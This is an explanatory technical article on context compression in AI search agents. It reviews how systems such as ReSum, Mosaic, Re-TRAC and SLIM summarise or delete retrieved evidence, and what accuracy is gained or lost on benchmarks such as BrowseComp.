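# Context compression in agentic search: what is lost when retrieved evidence is summarised before answering

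## How a search agent works and why its history is shortened

A search agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that repeatedly searches, reads the results and decides what to do next before it answers a question. One run can take dozens of searches or more, and the results soon exceed the amount of text the model can use at once. Most systems therefore shorten the record of the run as it proceeds, commonly by having a model replace it with a summary. This shortening is called context compression, and it can involve summarising, selecting or deleting text. It saves money and sometimes improves answers, but the model then answers from a condensed account of the evidence, and anyone who checks the answer may have only that account to check it against.

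### The search loop

A search agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model the user's question, together with standing instructions and a list of tools. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, gave their agents a tool that returns the top ten results for a query, a tool that opens a page and extracts what bears on the agent's goal, and a tool that hands in the final answer. A run then goes like this:

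1. The model reads the question, reasons in writing about where to begin, and requests a search.
2. The program runs the search and adds the results (titles, addresses, short descriptions) to the record.
3. The model picks a page worth opening, and the program adds text from that page.
4. The model reasons about what the page contributes. It may confirm a clue, exclude a candidate or supply a name to look up.
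5. The model issues its next query, and the cycle repeats until it hands in an answer or hits a limit on the number of turns, which Xia and colleagues set at 100.

Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model has no memory between steps beyond what the program sends it again. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), the company's account of its own coding agent, explains that every request therefore carries the instructions, the tool descriptions and the complete conversation so far, so each request is longer than the last. The search history is this growing record of queries, retrieved text, reasoning and actions.

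Most experiments on search agents use BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), human trainers wrote questions that were hard to solve but had short, easily verified answers, and confirmed that the ChatGPT of the time could not solve them. One question asks for a publication from before June 2023 on cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, with three co-authors, one of whom had been an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom held a PhD. The answer is a text on the science of bread. Because BrowseComp runs on the live web, which changes over time, Chen, Ma and colleagues built a version with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, described in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They had a model find pages supporting each clue, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking them,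 after which 830 questions remained. Each question has, on average, about 6 supporting documents and 76 "hard negatives", pages that a search on part of the question returns but that do not support the answer. Because the annotators marked the supporting documents, researchers can check whether an agent found them and whether a summary kept what they contained.

Both benchmarks have weaknesses. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that BrowseComp's answers increasingly leak through papers, leaderboards and logs, and that the BrowseComp-Plus collection is small compared with what a search agent normally faces. The strongest models also score close to the maximum on the original BrowseComp. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 91.5% for the model of that name, released in September 2026. Many such scores were achieved with context compression. Claude Opus 5, for example,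 scored 90.8% with a budget of 10 million tokens and a summary whenever the history reached 200,000 tokens, according to Steel.dev's public list of results.

### Tokens, the context window and context rot

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at one call. GLM-4.7, one of the models Xia and colleagues tested, has a window of about 200,000 tokens, and Claude Fable 5 has a window of one million. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average 5,179 words, so forty full documents would exceed the smaller window. When a request exceeds the limit, the model's provider rejects it.

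A model's accuracy often falls as its input grows, well before the input reaches the model's length limit. This is called context rot, a term that spread with *Context Rot* (2025), for which the database company Chroma tested 18 models. Its researchers hid one sentence in a long stretch of essays or papers and asked a question that the sentence answered, then lengthened the surrounding text while keeping the question and the sentence the same. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and fell further when they added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that do not answer the question. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about supplied documents. All 26 models tested at both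 32,000 and 128,000 tokens did worse at the longer length. Fabrication also rose for most of them, and for GLM 4.5 Air it rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

It is tempting to conclude that length itself does the damage, and for plain retrieval this looks wrong. A model distributes weight over its input by a mechanism called attention. Each token receives a score, and the share of attention that lands on the evidence is

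$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the score of the evidence and the $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. Suppose the evidence contributes 100 to the denominator. A thousand irrelevant tokens contributing 0.01 each still leave it 91% of the attention, while five near-copies contributing 80 each leave it 20%.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested five small open models on recalling a made-up code for a named thing, such as a river. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 0.96 or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the correct one, some of which gave the river a different code. Nearly all of the loss came from these contradicting statements. Du and colleagues (2025) had found that accuracy still fell when they hid the filler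 from the model's attention, which suggested that length alone caused the loss. Liu repeated the manipulation and found a case where hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points but leaving it visible did not lower it at all, so the hiding itself was harmful.

These results come from models of at most 3 billion parameters on one synthetic task. Liu also found that blank padding made one of them much worse at multiple-choice questions, so length may still matter for reasoning. Chroma's results are compatible with Liu's because its filler was real prose and its hidden sentences dealt with subjects common in that prose. A search history is probably closer to the bad case than the good one, because the pages a query returns tend to resemble one another and name rival candidates.

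Xia and colleagues ran four large open models on three search benchmarks, including both versions of BrowseComp, and classified how each run ended. As histories grew, accuracy fell sharply, and more runs ended with the model giving up or offering an answer that was wrong and that it admitted it had not verified. On BrowseComp, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of those two ways, after an average of only 28 tool calls. Harder questions lead to longer runs, which must account for part of the decline. But the same endings were common among failed runs on questions that the model got right at least four times in five. Among histories of similar length, they were also more frequent when more of the steps had been fruitless. Telling the model to keep searching barely reduced the share of runs that ended these ways, from 58.2% to 57.8%, which suggests that the accumulated history was part of the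 problem.

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) use "effective context window" for the length beyond which a model's reasoning is no longer good enough, which is often far below the official limit. The gap between the two is closing in the newest models. On a test that asks for one particular item among eight similar ones, in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra against 73.8% for its predecessor. Kimi (2026) reports that its K3 model scored 91.2 on BrowseComp with summaries starting at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 with a full million-token window and no shortening. For a model like K3, context rot has little effect on this benchmark, and the remaining reasons to shorten are cost and the hard limit.

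### Three ways to shorten a history

The crudest method deletes old results by rule. In one variant that Xia and colleagues tested, the program drops every tool result except the latest once the history reaches a set length; in another, it keeps the three most recent turns whole and removes older results. The model's own reasoning stays in the history, so the model can still see that it opened a page and what it made of the contents. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes clearing old tool results as one of the safest and lightest forms of shortening because an agent rarely needs the raw text again. An agent that must later defend its answer is more likely to need that text.

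A system can instead select parts of the history, scoring each for importance and keeping the highest-scoring ones in their original wording. These parts range from whole messages to single tokens. LLMLingua, for example, deletes tokens that carry little information.

A model can also write a summary that replaces the earlier history, which is called compaction. The coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all use this method, some of them after trying deletion. Because the summary is new text, it can merge ten pages into a sentence, which selection cannot do, but it can also contain a sentence that none of the pages supports. Tirmazi and colleagues treat deletion and selection as one class because both keep only material from the original, and they prove that for some questions a freely written summary needs less space.

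Some systems divide the work among several agents, and in these, summarising also happens when sub-agents report to a lead agent. Anthropic describes sub-agents that may each read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens to the lead agent, which does not receive the pages themselves.

### Facts and reasoning

Summaries differ in what they record. A useful-facts summary is a short list of findings taken from retrieved text and judged relevant to the question. A reasoning summary is a short account of what the agent has inferred, what it has ruled out and what it still has to check. Take an invented question: which engineer designed a harbour crane that was still working in 1950, and also wrote a book on beekeeping? The history, with most of the retrieved text left out:

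A search agent looks for engineers who wrote beekeeping manuals and finds a library catalogue entry for *The Cottage Hive* (1924) by H. Marrow, civil engineer. It then searches for Marrow and harbour cranes and finds a local history society's 3,000-word page on Port Harrick. One sentence is relevant: "The steam crane, which some attribute to Marrow, worked until 1953." The page also mentions another engineer, E. Lorne. The agent reasons that Marrow wrote the book, but that his link to the crane is hearsay and Lorne might be the designer. It searches for Lorne and finds an obituary that mentions a dredger and a book on roses. It concludes that Lorne does not fit, and that the port authority's archive may show who designed the crane.

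A useful-facts summary of this might be:

> H. Marrow, a civil engineer, wrote *The Cottage Hive* (1924). The steam crane at Port Harrick worked until 1953; some attribute it to Marrow.

And a reasoning summary:

> Marrow is the leading candidate. Lorne does not fit. Still to check: who designed the crane. Try the port authority's archive.

If the summary keeps only the facts, the model may well search for Lorne again. It won't have the crane's date or the book's title if the summary keeps only the reasoning. Many systems prompt the model to include both in one summary. For example, the compaction prompt in Pi, Earendil's agent, has sections for the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions. Neither of the summaries above includes the address of the history society's page, and a model writing under a length limit could easily also drop the words "some attribute it to".

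### Why the summary travels forward

After compaction, the program builds its next request from the instructions, the tool descriptions, the summary and a few recent turns, which it leaves unchanged. Pi keeps about 20,000 tokens of recent messages, which Earendil puts at roughly 5 to 20 turns. Agents often store the full transcript of a session, and storage space is not the constraint, but the older turns are no longer sent to the model. If the summary left out the obituary's mention of roses, the model cannot consult it, even though the stored transcript still contains it.

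An agent could in principle reread that file before every call and write a new summary for the current question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, at the prices of Claude Fable 5. Reading the history costs $8 at $10 per million tokens, and writing the summary costs $5 at $50 per million, so each query costs $13 before the model begins to answer. Writing the summary alone takes about 26 minutes at roughly 65 tokens a second. Both the cost and the delay increase as the history grows.

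A summary of 2,000 tokens, rather than 100,000, would cost 10 cents to write and take about half a minute, so the delay would no longer be a strong objection. Reading the input would still cost $8, or $400 if the agent did this before each of fifty calls. Prompt caching, a discount that providers offer on input that begins exactly as an earlier request did, could lower the reading cost considerably. However, a new summary reduces the discount on later requests. As Earendil explains, the provider must process again everything after the first changed token. This happens once if the agent keeps the same summary, but on every call if it rewrites the summary each time.

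Deployed agents write the summary once and carry it forward. When the context window fills again, they start the next summary from the previous one. One exception is an experimental setting in Codex that OpenAI introduced with GPT-6 Astra. With this setting, the model keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows for details missing from its notes.

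## How retrieved pages become a short summary

Search agents condense text at three points: when they read a page, when the history nears the length limit, and between one attempt at a question and the next. The model that writes the summary is the compactor, and the model that continues the task from it is the executor, though one model often does both jobs. Many systems condense at more than one point, so a later compactor often reads text that an earlier one has already shortened.

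Models summarised retrieved text before search agents existed. *SimpleDeepSearcher* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists among its predecessors systems from 2023 and 2024 in which a model summarised retrieved passages before answering, but the designers fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

### Each page as the agent reads it

In SimpleDeepSearcher, a search agent built by Sun and colleagues, a separate model condenses the results of every search, and the agent sees only the condensed version. After the agent writes a query, the program fetches pages and passes them to this model, QwQ-32B, along with the query and the agent's reasoning so far. QwQ-32B is instructed to extract whatever helps with the current query and integrate it into the earlier reasoning. It returns a passage under the heading "Final Information", and the agent continues reasoning from that passage.

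The compactor does not receive the original question, so its only information about the question comes from what the agent's reasoning restates. It also has no instruction to name the pages it used. Because it combines several pages into one passage, a reader may be unable to tell which page supplied which fact.

Sun and colleagues counted how often the correct answer appeared in the search results and how often it appeared in the summaries, using three sets of questions that require facts from several pages. For their trained agent of 7 billion parameters, the figures were 67.7% and 58.4%, a loss of about one in seven of the answers that the search had found. For the same agent before training, they were 45.5% and 36.3%, a loss of one in five. Some of this loss may be harmless, since a short answer can occur on a page by accident. But the test looks only for the final answer, which a compactor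 is probably more likely to keep than a detail that matters only to a later clue.

Accuracy depended heavily on which model served as the compactor. A trained 7-billion-parameter agent correctly answered 36.9% of 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, when QwQ-32B wrote the summaries, but only 21.4% when it wrote its own. When the agent's base model, which had no search training, wrote them instead, accuracy was 26.2%. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on a narrow set of 871 search examples had weakened the agent's ability to summarise long texts.

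Systems that open pages one at a time often use a different instruction, which has spread from one to the next with small changes. It appears almost word for word in *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025), in the page-reading tool that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RE-TRAC*, gave their agents, and in *G-ReAct* (2026). *SearchArt* (2026) has a close variant. When the agent opens a page it also writes a goal, a sentence or so on what it wants to learn. The compactor receives the page and the goal, and typically returns three things:

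- a rationale, which locates the parts of the page that bear on the goal
- the evidence, meaning the relevant passages in their original wording as far as possible
- a summary paragraph

The evidence field is a safeguard because it lets the agent read the page's own words, but it does not always reach the agent. When Zhu and colleagues adapted the tool to the format GLM models expect, they passed the agent only the summary.

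In all of these designs, the compactor is given the agent's goal for the current page but has no information about what the agent will need later. For the question about the engineer who designed a harbour crane and wrote a book on beekeeping, the agent might open the local history society's page with the goal "find out whether H. Marrow designed the crane". A good compactor would return the sentence about the attribution and leave out the mention of E. Lorne, because the goal does not mention other candidates. Lorne turned out not to fit, so the omission would save a search. But if the page had mentioned Lorne's articles on hives, the compactor might well have dropped the best lead on the page, and the agent would have had no sign that anything was missing. A later summary of the whole history could not restore the lead, because it never entered the history.

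The instruction in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) makes this worse in one respect, since it tells the compactor to ignore unrelated content. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) instead requires its compactor to cover the page's overall key points, not just the parts related to the goal, in no more than five sentences. That would help when the page's main subject matters later, but five sentences on a 3,000-word page would still probably leave out Lorne, whom the page mentions in passing.

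The text that page-level compactors write tends to be accurate. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) examined three systems that produce long reports with citations, and checked sampled sentences from each component against that component's input. A sentence counted as a mistake if the input did not support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete. Components that condensed one document at a time had error rates of 0.9% to 14.9%. The rate was 62.0% for a component of Nvidia's AI-Q that writes a single summary of all the documents a query returns.

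The gap does not come from the number of documents alone, because the systems use different models, and for components that copy out passages, Hirsch and colleagues checked only whether the cut had removed necessary context. The judge was also a model, and its judgements exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences. More important here, the method can't detect omissions, so a summary that leaves out Lorne and gets everything else right would pass.

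### The whole history when it grows too long

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSum*, let the agent run as usual until its history approaches the limit, which was 32,000 tokens in their main experiments. If $q$ is the question and $\mathcal{H}$ the history, the compactor then reads $\mathcal{H}$ and writes a summary $s$, and the program makes the replacement

$$\mathcal{H} \leftarrow (q, s).$$

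The agent resumes with only the question and the summary. Compaction removes even the most recent turns, which Earendil's Pi would have kept. The compactor itself reads extracts rather than full pages, because a separate model has already condensed each page to suit the agent's goal at that point.

The compactor must include only information that is certain and explicitly stated in the history, and must not mention anything "uncertain, insufficient, or cannot be confirmed". This guards against invention, but it also instructs the compactor to delete doubts. The rule is ambiguous for the words "which some attribute to Marrow" in the crane example. The compactor could drop them as uncertain, or keep them because the page explicitly states the attribution.

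Wu and colleagues also chose not to ask the compactor for a list of gaps or a plan. They feared that this would interfere with consolidating the evidence, and that an agent given a list of gaps would keep checking the same things. They report that compactors include gaps and next steps anyway when needed.

In one of their published runs, a BrowseComp question asked for the jump heights that a study had recorded for two species of flea. The summary gave 15.5 cm for the cat flea and listed the dog flea's figure as missing. The agent searched for the missing figure, and the first result gave 15.5 cm for the dog flea and 13.2 cm for the cat flea. The summary had attached a correct number to the wrong species. The agent ended with the right answer, but it had searched because the compactor mentioned a gap, despite an instruction not to. If the summary had given both numbers but swapped them, the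 agent would have had little reason to search.

The agent may also have lost information at the page level in the same run. It needed to know the authors' university, which an extract from the study's PubMed page had not settled. It then opened the journal's page for the study to find the number of fleas, and afterwards took three more steps looking for the university before it found the name in the full paper. Journal pages normally list affiliations, so this page may have named the university, and the agent may have missed it because its goal was to find something else.

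Wu and colleagues trained a model specifically to write these summaries. They chose GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher after comparing summaries of a run about conference deadlines. Its summary organised the evidence by conference and gave a source for every item. They then collected more than 9,000 pairs of histories and teacher-written summaries, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B, to reproduce the summaries. The resulting model, ReSumTool-30B, reported the deadlines and rankings correctly when given the same run, but where the teacher had cited sources, it wrote only that "multiple CCF ranking sources" confirmed a ranking. This is a single example, but the model is not instructed to cite sources, so it can omit them and still follow the instruction.

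The main experiments used three sizes of an agent called WebSailor, with at most 60 tool calls per question. Accuracy on BrowseComp, in per cent, was:

| How the agent handled a full window | 3B agent | 7B agent | 30B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, counted as a failure | 3.3 | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| Kept the latest 22,000 tokens | 3.8 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Summary by Qwen3-30B, not specially trained | 4.2 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
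| Summary by ReSumTool-30B | 6.8 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Summary by GPT-OSS-120B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 18.8 |

Across BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and GAIA, summaries by ReSumTool-30B raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points over the agent that stopped. Part of this gain must come from extra steps, since an agent that summarises can keep searching. The second row is a fairer comparison because that agent could also keep searching. In the third row, an untrained compactor of the same size, given the same instruction, produced almost no gain, so the benefit depends heavily on which model writes the summary.

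The gain also shrinks as the context window grows. With Tongyi-DeepResearch, a stronger agent, ReSum raised BrowseComp accuracy from 27.7% to 34.5% at 32,000 tokens, and from 42.2% to 44.5% at 128,000.

In a further step Wu and colleagues trained the agents, but not the compactor, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions. The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and attempt $g$ earns a reward $R_g$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The training signal is

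$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{R_g - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}.$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each of those two gets a training signal of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Summaries divide a long attempt into segments, and every segment receives the whole attempt's signal. A successful attempt therefore reinforces all of its steps, including those whose results were left out of the summary. In the paper's tables, accuracy after this training averaged 8.9 points above the untrained agent that stopped at the limit, and 4.4 points above ReSum without training. The abstract gives the further gain as 8.2%. Familiarity with summaries seems to matter, since the 30B agent scored 18.3% on BrowseComp after this training, against 15.0% when Wu and colleagues trained it without summaries and then ran it with them.

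*Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) condenses the session at the same point, but with almost the opposite instruction. Its compactor must preserve the original question, useful evidence, source names or addresses when available, failed searches, uncertainty and promising next steps, but must not answer the question. It reads the session as a numbered record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and complete tool responses. The record is marked as quoted data so that the compactor does not follow instructions in it. The next session starts with the question, the summary and an instruction to continue rather than start over.

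In Mosaic the same model searches and summarises, and the training covers both. For each summary, Xu and colleagues compute how easily the model could produce the correct answer $y^*$ from the full history $h^-$ and from the new, shorter context $h^+$:

$$r = \Phi(h^+, y^*) - \Phi(h^-, y^*),$$

where $\Phi$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the correct answer. If those tokens had a typical probability of 0.5 before the summary and 0.25 after it, $r$ is about −0.69, which marks the summary as harmful compared with one that kept the probability level. This is a direct penalty for losing what the answer depends on. However, $r$ would also rise if the summary simply asserted a correct guess, with no evidence behind it.

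Xu and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Without training, its BrowseComp score improved only slightly with summaries, from 23.2% in a single session to 24.8%. It reached 35.3% when they trained it with one signal for the whole attempt, and 38.9% with the full method, which also discourages unnecessary sessions.

### A whole attempt before the next one

An agent can also finish an attempt, summarise it and start again. Zhu and colleagues designed Re-TRAC to work this way after examining failed BrowseComp runs. They used GPT-5 to classify the failures, and it labelled 93.0% of GLM-4.7's failed runs and 83.4% of Tongyi-DeepResearch's as cases where the agent planned to follow at least one lead but never did.

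When attempt $t$ ends, because the model has answered or filled its window, the program appends an instruction to the history and the model writes a structured state:

$$S_t \leftarrow \text{Compress}(\tau_t, S_{t-1}),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the attempt and $S_{t-1}$ the previous state. The next attempt opens with this state and an otherwise empty history. After eight attempts, the last answer counts.

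The basic version of the state has five fields:

- the current answer, or "None" if no answer is certain
- every fact found, with its source, its address and a mark for whether it is verified, unverified or partly verified
- conclusions, each linked to the facts that support it
- a list of the pages visited and their verification status
- uncertainties and gaps

The compactor must also label inferences as inferences and give both sides when sources conflict. In the crane example, the second field could contain "some attribute the steam crane to Marrow", the address of the history society's page, and "verified: partial". This preserves the claim's provenance (where it came from) and the fact that it is hearsay.

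For stronger models, Zhu and colleagues add three fields, which record failed or abandoned plans, leads the agent found but never pursued, and candidates it discarded on unverified assumptions. Lorne might belong in the last field, because the agent ruled Lorne out based on one obituary, which could be incomplete.

The verification marks need some caution because the compactor assigns them from the history, which contains GPT-4o-mini's extracts instead of the pages. "Verified: yes" means that a model judged the claim to have enough support, whether or not anyone opened the page again.

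An agent can rely too heavily even on a summary this careful. In early experiments, this kept the agent on its earlier line of search in the next attempt. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a message telling the model that the summary is a suggestion, may contain hallucinations or premature conclusions, and can be disregarded. With this message, OpenAI's o3 reached 71.7% accuracy after eight attempts at 300 BrowseComp questions, against 68.9% without it. The difference is only about eight questions, but the version with the message was more accurate in every round from the second onward.

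In the main comparison on those questions, o3's accuracy rose from 54.9% with one attempt to 69.8% with eight linked attempts. Eight independent attempts, combined by a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence, reached 69.0% but used about twice the resources. The gap was larger for GLM-4.7, which reached 60.7% with linked attempts and 48.0% with the weighted vote. Zhu and colleagues attribute this larger gap to GLM-4.7 being worse at judging its own answers.

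The paper's appendix reports a less favourable result for linked attempts. With o3, at least one of eight linked attempts was right on 71.1% of the questions, compared with 81.7% for eight independent attempts. All five models compared show a gap, ranging from 5 to 11 points. The shared summary seems to narrow the search, even with a message that encourages new directions. However, once a linked attempt finds a correct answer, later attempts usually keep it, whereas independent attempts need a separate step to pick the right answer out of eight.

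The quality of the compactor mattered for small models here too. A 4-billion-parameter agent that Zhu and colleagues trained for Re-TRAC scored 30.0% with its own summaries and 38.5% with GLM-4.7's. Their 30-billion-parameter agent scored about the same with its own summaries (53.0%) as with GLM-4.7's (52.4%).

### What the instructions request

The table shows which of four kinds of information each instruction explicitly requests.

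| Instruction | Text condensed | Sources | Failed searches | Uncertainty | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: SimpleDeepSearcher | Pages from one search | No | No | No | No |
| Page-and-goal template | One page | No | No | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues: ReSum | History | No | No | No, must leave it out | No, by design |
| Xu and colleagues: Mosaic | History | Yes, when available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
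| Zhu and colleagues: Re-TRAC, basic | Attempt | Yes, with verification status | In part | Yes | No |
| Zhu and colleagues: Re-TRAC, with audit | Attempt | Yes, with verification status | Yes | Yes | Yes, as leads not yet pursued |

The missing sources matter least for the page-and-goal template, because the program can attach the address of the page it fetched. They matter more for ReSum, where the summary replaces the only copy of the addresses available to the agent.

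General-purpose tools tend to focus on what the model needs to continue the task. By default, Inspect, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), instructs the model to record the task, the current state, important discoveries and next steps.

None of the four papers in the table compares compaction instructions while keeping the model and the rest of the system the same, so it is hard to say how much Mosaic's request for uncertainty or Re-TRAC's audit fields contribute to accuracy. The ReSum figures do show that two models can follow the same instruction with very different results. Many products let developers replace the default instruction, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends doing so when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. This is hard to do in advance for a search agent, because the details a later turn will need often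 depend on pages the agent has not yet found.

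## When a shorter history gives better answers

The answer to a search question usually depends on a few sentences, while the agent's history may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Shortening that history can improve the answer because the model has less irrelevant text to read and more reliably uses the evidence it has found. The agent can also keep searching after the full history would have filled the context window. A summary will drop some evidence, but the agent has often already noted what it needed from a page and can usually reopen it, so the gains may often outweigh the loss.

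### Finding evidence and using it

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, write an agent's accuracy as a product:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(R) \times P(U \mid R)$$

Here $R$ means that the agent has retrieved at least one passage with enough evidence to answer, and $U$ means that the model uses this evidence in its answer. The formula leaves out questions that the model gets right from memory. Most work on search agents aims to raise $P(R)$, but Lu and colleagues argue that $P(U \mid R)$ is often the bottleneck. In a pilot study they always gave the model the evidence, so that $P(R) = 1$, and added varying amounts of irrelevant text. Accuracy fell as its share grew.

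They explain this with a simple model. Suppose a history has $N$ passages, one of which contains the evidence, and the reader can effectively take in only $T$ of them. It then notices the evidence with probability $T/N$. If another component first selects the useful text, and keeps the evidence with probability $q$, the reader does better with the selection whenever

$$q > \frac{T}{N}.$$

An invented example shows how a summary that loses evidence can still lead to more correct answers than the full history. An agent works on 100 questions and finds the evidence for 80 of them. The reader takes in only 25 of the 40 passages in each history. When it takes in the evidence, it answers correctly 80% of the time. A summary is short enough to read in full but keeps the evidence in only 75% of cases.

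| What the model answers from | Evidence found | Evidence taken in | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, reader takes in 25 of 40 passages | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Summary that keeps the evidence 75% of the time | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| Full history, reader takes in 35 of 40 passages | 80 | 70 | 56 |

The summary loses the evidence for 20 questions, but the weaker reader still answers eight more questions correctly from it than from the full history. The summary would give this reader more correct answers as long as it kept the evidence more than 62.5% of the time (25/40). If the losses are spread evenly, the summary drops the evidence for ten of the 40 questions that the reader would have got right from the full history, so about 18 others must have changed from wrong to right. With a stronger reader that takes in 35 passages, the same summary gives eight fewer correct answers than the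 full history.

This model favours condensing by assuming that $q$ is independent of $N$. The compactor is usually a language model reading the same long text, so the same distractions can affect it. This matters little when the compactor reads one page at a time, but more in compaction, when it reads the whole history at its longest.

Lu and colleagues tested the idea with a component that predicts where the useful passages begin and end. A program then copies out those passages word for word, and the answering model is given nothing else. Across six sets of factual questions, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024, from 19.1% to 33.0% without any change to that model. Two of the sets had also supplied training data, but the average over the other four rose by a similar amount, from 20.7% to 33.6%. This is good evidence that irrelevant text harms the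 answers of a weak model like this one. Because the method selects passages rather than summarising them, it is weaker evidence that a written summary would help as much.

### Searching for longer

Condensing can also raise $P(R)$, because a shorter history leaves room for more searches. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested a plain agent whose only tool fetched the text of all ten results for every query. With OpenAI's o3, this agent answered 7.0% of 300 BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 17.0% for o3 without search. The agent's histories kept overflowing the context window, at which point the program made the model answer without tools.

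Their own system, SLIM, makes three changes:

- The search tool returns only titles, addresses and short descriptions.
- A separate browse tool opens one page that the agent has chosen, and returns the section whose wording best matches what the agent is looking for.
- After every 50 turns, the model summarises the whole conversation and continues from the summary.

Yen and colleagues compared SLIM with Search-o1, an earlier system that also fetches every result but has a model summarise the pages before the agent sees them. The results with o3 were:

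| System | Turn limit | Accuracy on BrowseComp | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 without search | none | 17.0% | 0 | $0.08 |
| Plain agent | 10 | 7.0% | 22.9 | $0.18 |
| Search-o1 | 50 | 48.3% | 306.2 | $1.43 |
| Search-o1 | 100 | 55.7% | 456.7 | $2.47 |
| SLIM | 150 | 56.0% | 75.9 | $1.25 |

At a similar cost, SLIM was almost eight points more accurate than Search-o1 and made about a quarter as many tool calls. Search-o1 nearly matched SLIM's accuracy at twice the cost. The accuracy gap was also smaller when Yen and colleagues ran both systems three times, with SLIM averaging 53.0% and Search-o1 49.3%. SLIM still made far fewer tool calls, 51 against 299. Much of that difference comes from the design, since the count includes every page fetched and Search-o1 fetches ten per search.

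The periodic summary probably contributes less to these results than the separate tools. In the repeated runs, SLIM made 51 tool calls on average and summarised only every 50 turns, so many runs must have finished before the first summary or soon after it. A more direct test used GLM-4.7 Flash, a smaller open model. When Yen and colleagues had the program discard the history at the same point instead of summarising it, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 14.0% on BrowseComp, a difference of ten questions, and from 20.7% to 14.3% on DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark. On three other benchmarks, discarding the history scored about one point higher.

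Yen and colleagues also had a model check whether the correct answer had appeared in any tool result, which lets us estimate both factors in the formula. SLIM answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, and the answer appeared in its tool results for another 30.7% that it did not answer correctly. If the answer also appeared in every run that ended correctly, SLIM found it for 86.7% of questions and gave it in 65% of those cases. For Search-o1, the figures are 74.3% and 65%. SLIM's advantage therefore seems to come entirely from finding more of the answers. These estimates are rough because o3 can answer some questions from memory, and an answer can appear on a page without the evidence that identifies it as the answer.

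SLIM leaves a lot of evidence unused. In 69.7% of its wrong runs, the correct answer had already appeared in a tool result. But its failures were less misleading than Search-o1's. SLIM declined to answer 27.7% of all questions, compared with 4.3% for Search-o1. When it did give a wrong answer, 19.0% of the claims in its explanation had no support in what it had retrieved, compared with 46.8% for Search-o1.

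### Condensing results or the whole context

Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Agents*, tested condensing at two points in the same agent, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. Their component, AgentCompress, can filter each set of search results as it arrives. A small, fast model ranks the results by their titles and short descriptions and removes irrelevant ones such as advertisements, which make up about 20% of the search text. AgentCompress can also condense the whole context. After a round of searching, a small model summarises the accumulated tool results in the background while the agent carries on. The program then replaces those results with the summary and leaves the agent's own reasoning unchanged.

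On BrowseComp-zh, the Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, the agent scored 18.30% without either method. Condensing the search results raised the score to 21.80%, and condensing the whole context raised it to 19.03%. The benchmark has 289 questions, so the first gain is about ten questions and the second is about two, which could easily be chance. The larger gain came from discarding poor results before the agent read them, which involves no summary.

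Whole-context condensing was more useful for speed, cutting the time per question by 6% to 42% depending on hardware load. Keeping the agent's reasoning was essential. In an early version that kept only the summary, the agent lost track of its progress and failed to stop when it should have, which doubled the number of search rounds. In a later test, removing the reasoning increased turns by only 12%, but the agent still took about a third longer than with no condensing.

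Lin and colleagues also describe a case where ordinary summarising saved little. The average turn shrank from 8,500 tokens to 2,100, but the agent needed 14 turns instead of 4 because it had to look up details that the summary had left out. The total fell from about 34,000 tokens to 29,400.

### When deleting old results helps and when it hurts

The most systematic evidence on this exchange of tokens for turns comes from *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They studied masking, a form of deletion by rule in which the program replaces all but the five most recent tool results with placeholders. The agent keeps its reasoning and its record of tool calls, and can reopen any earlier page from a store outside the context window. Masking involves no summary, so it shows the effect of removing old text on its own.

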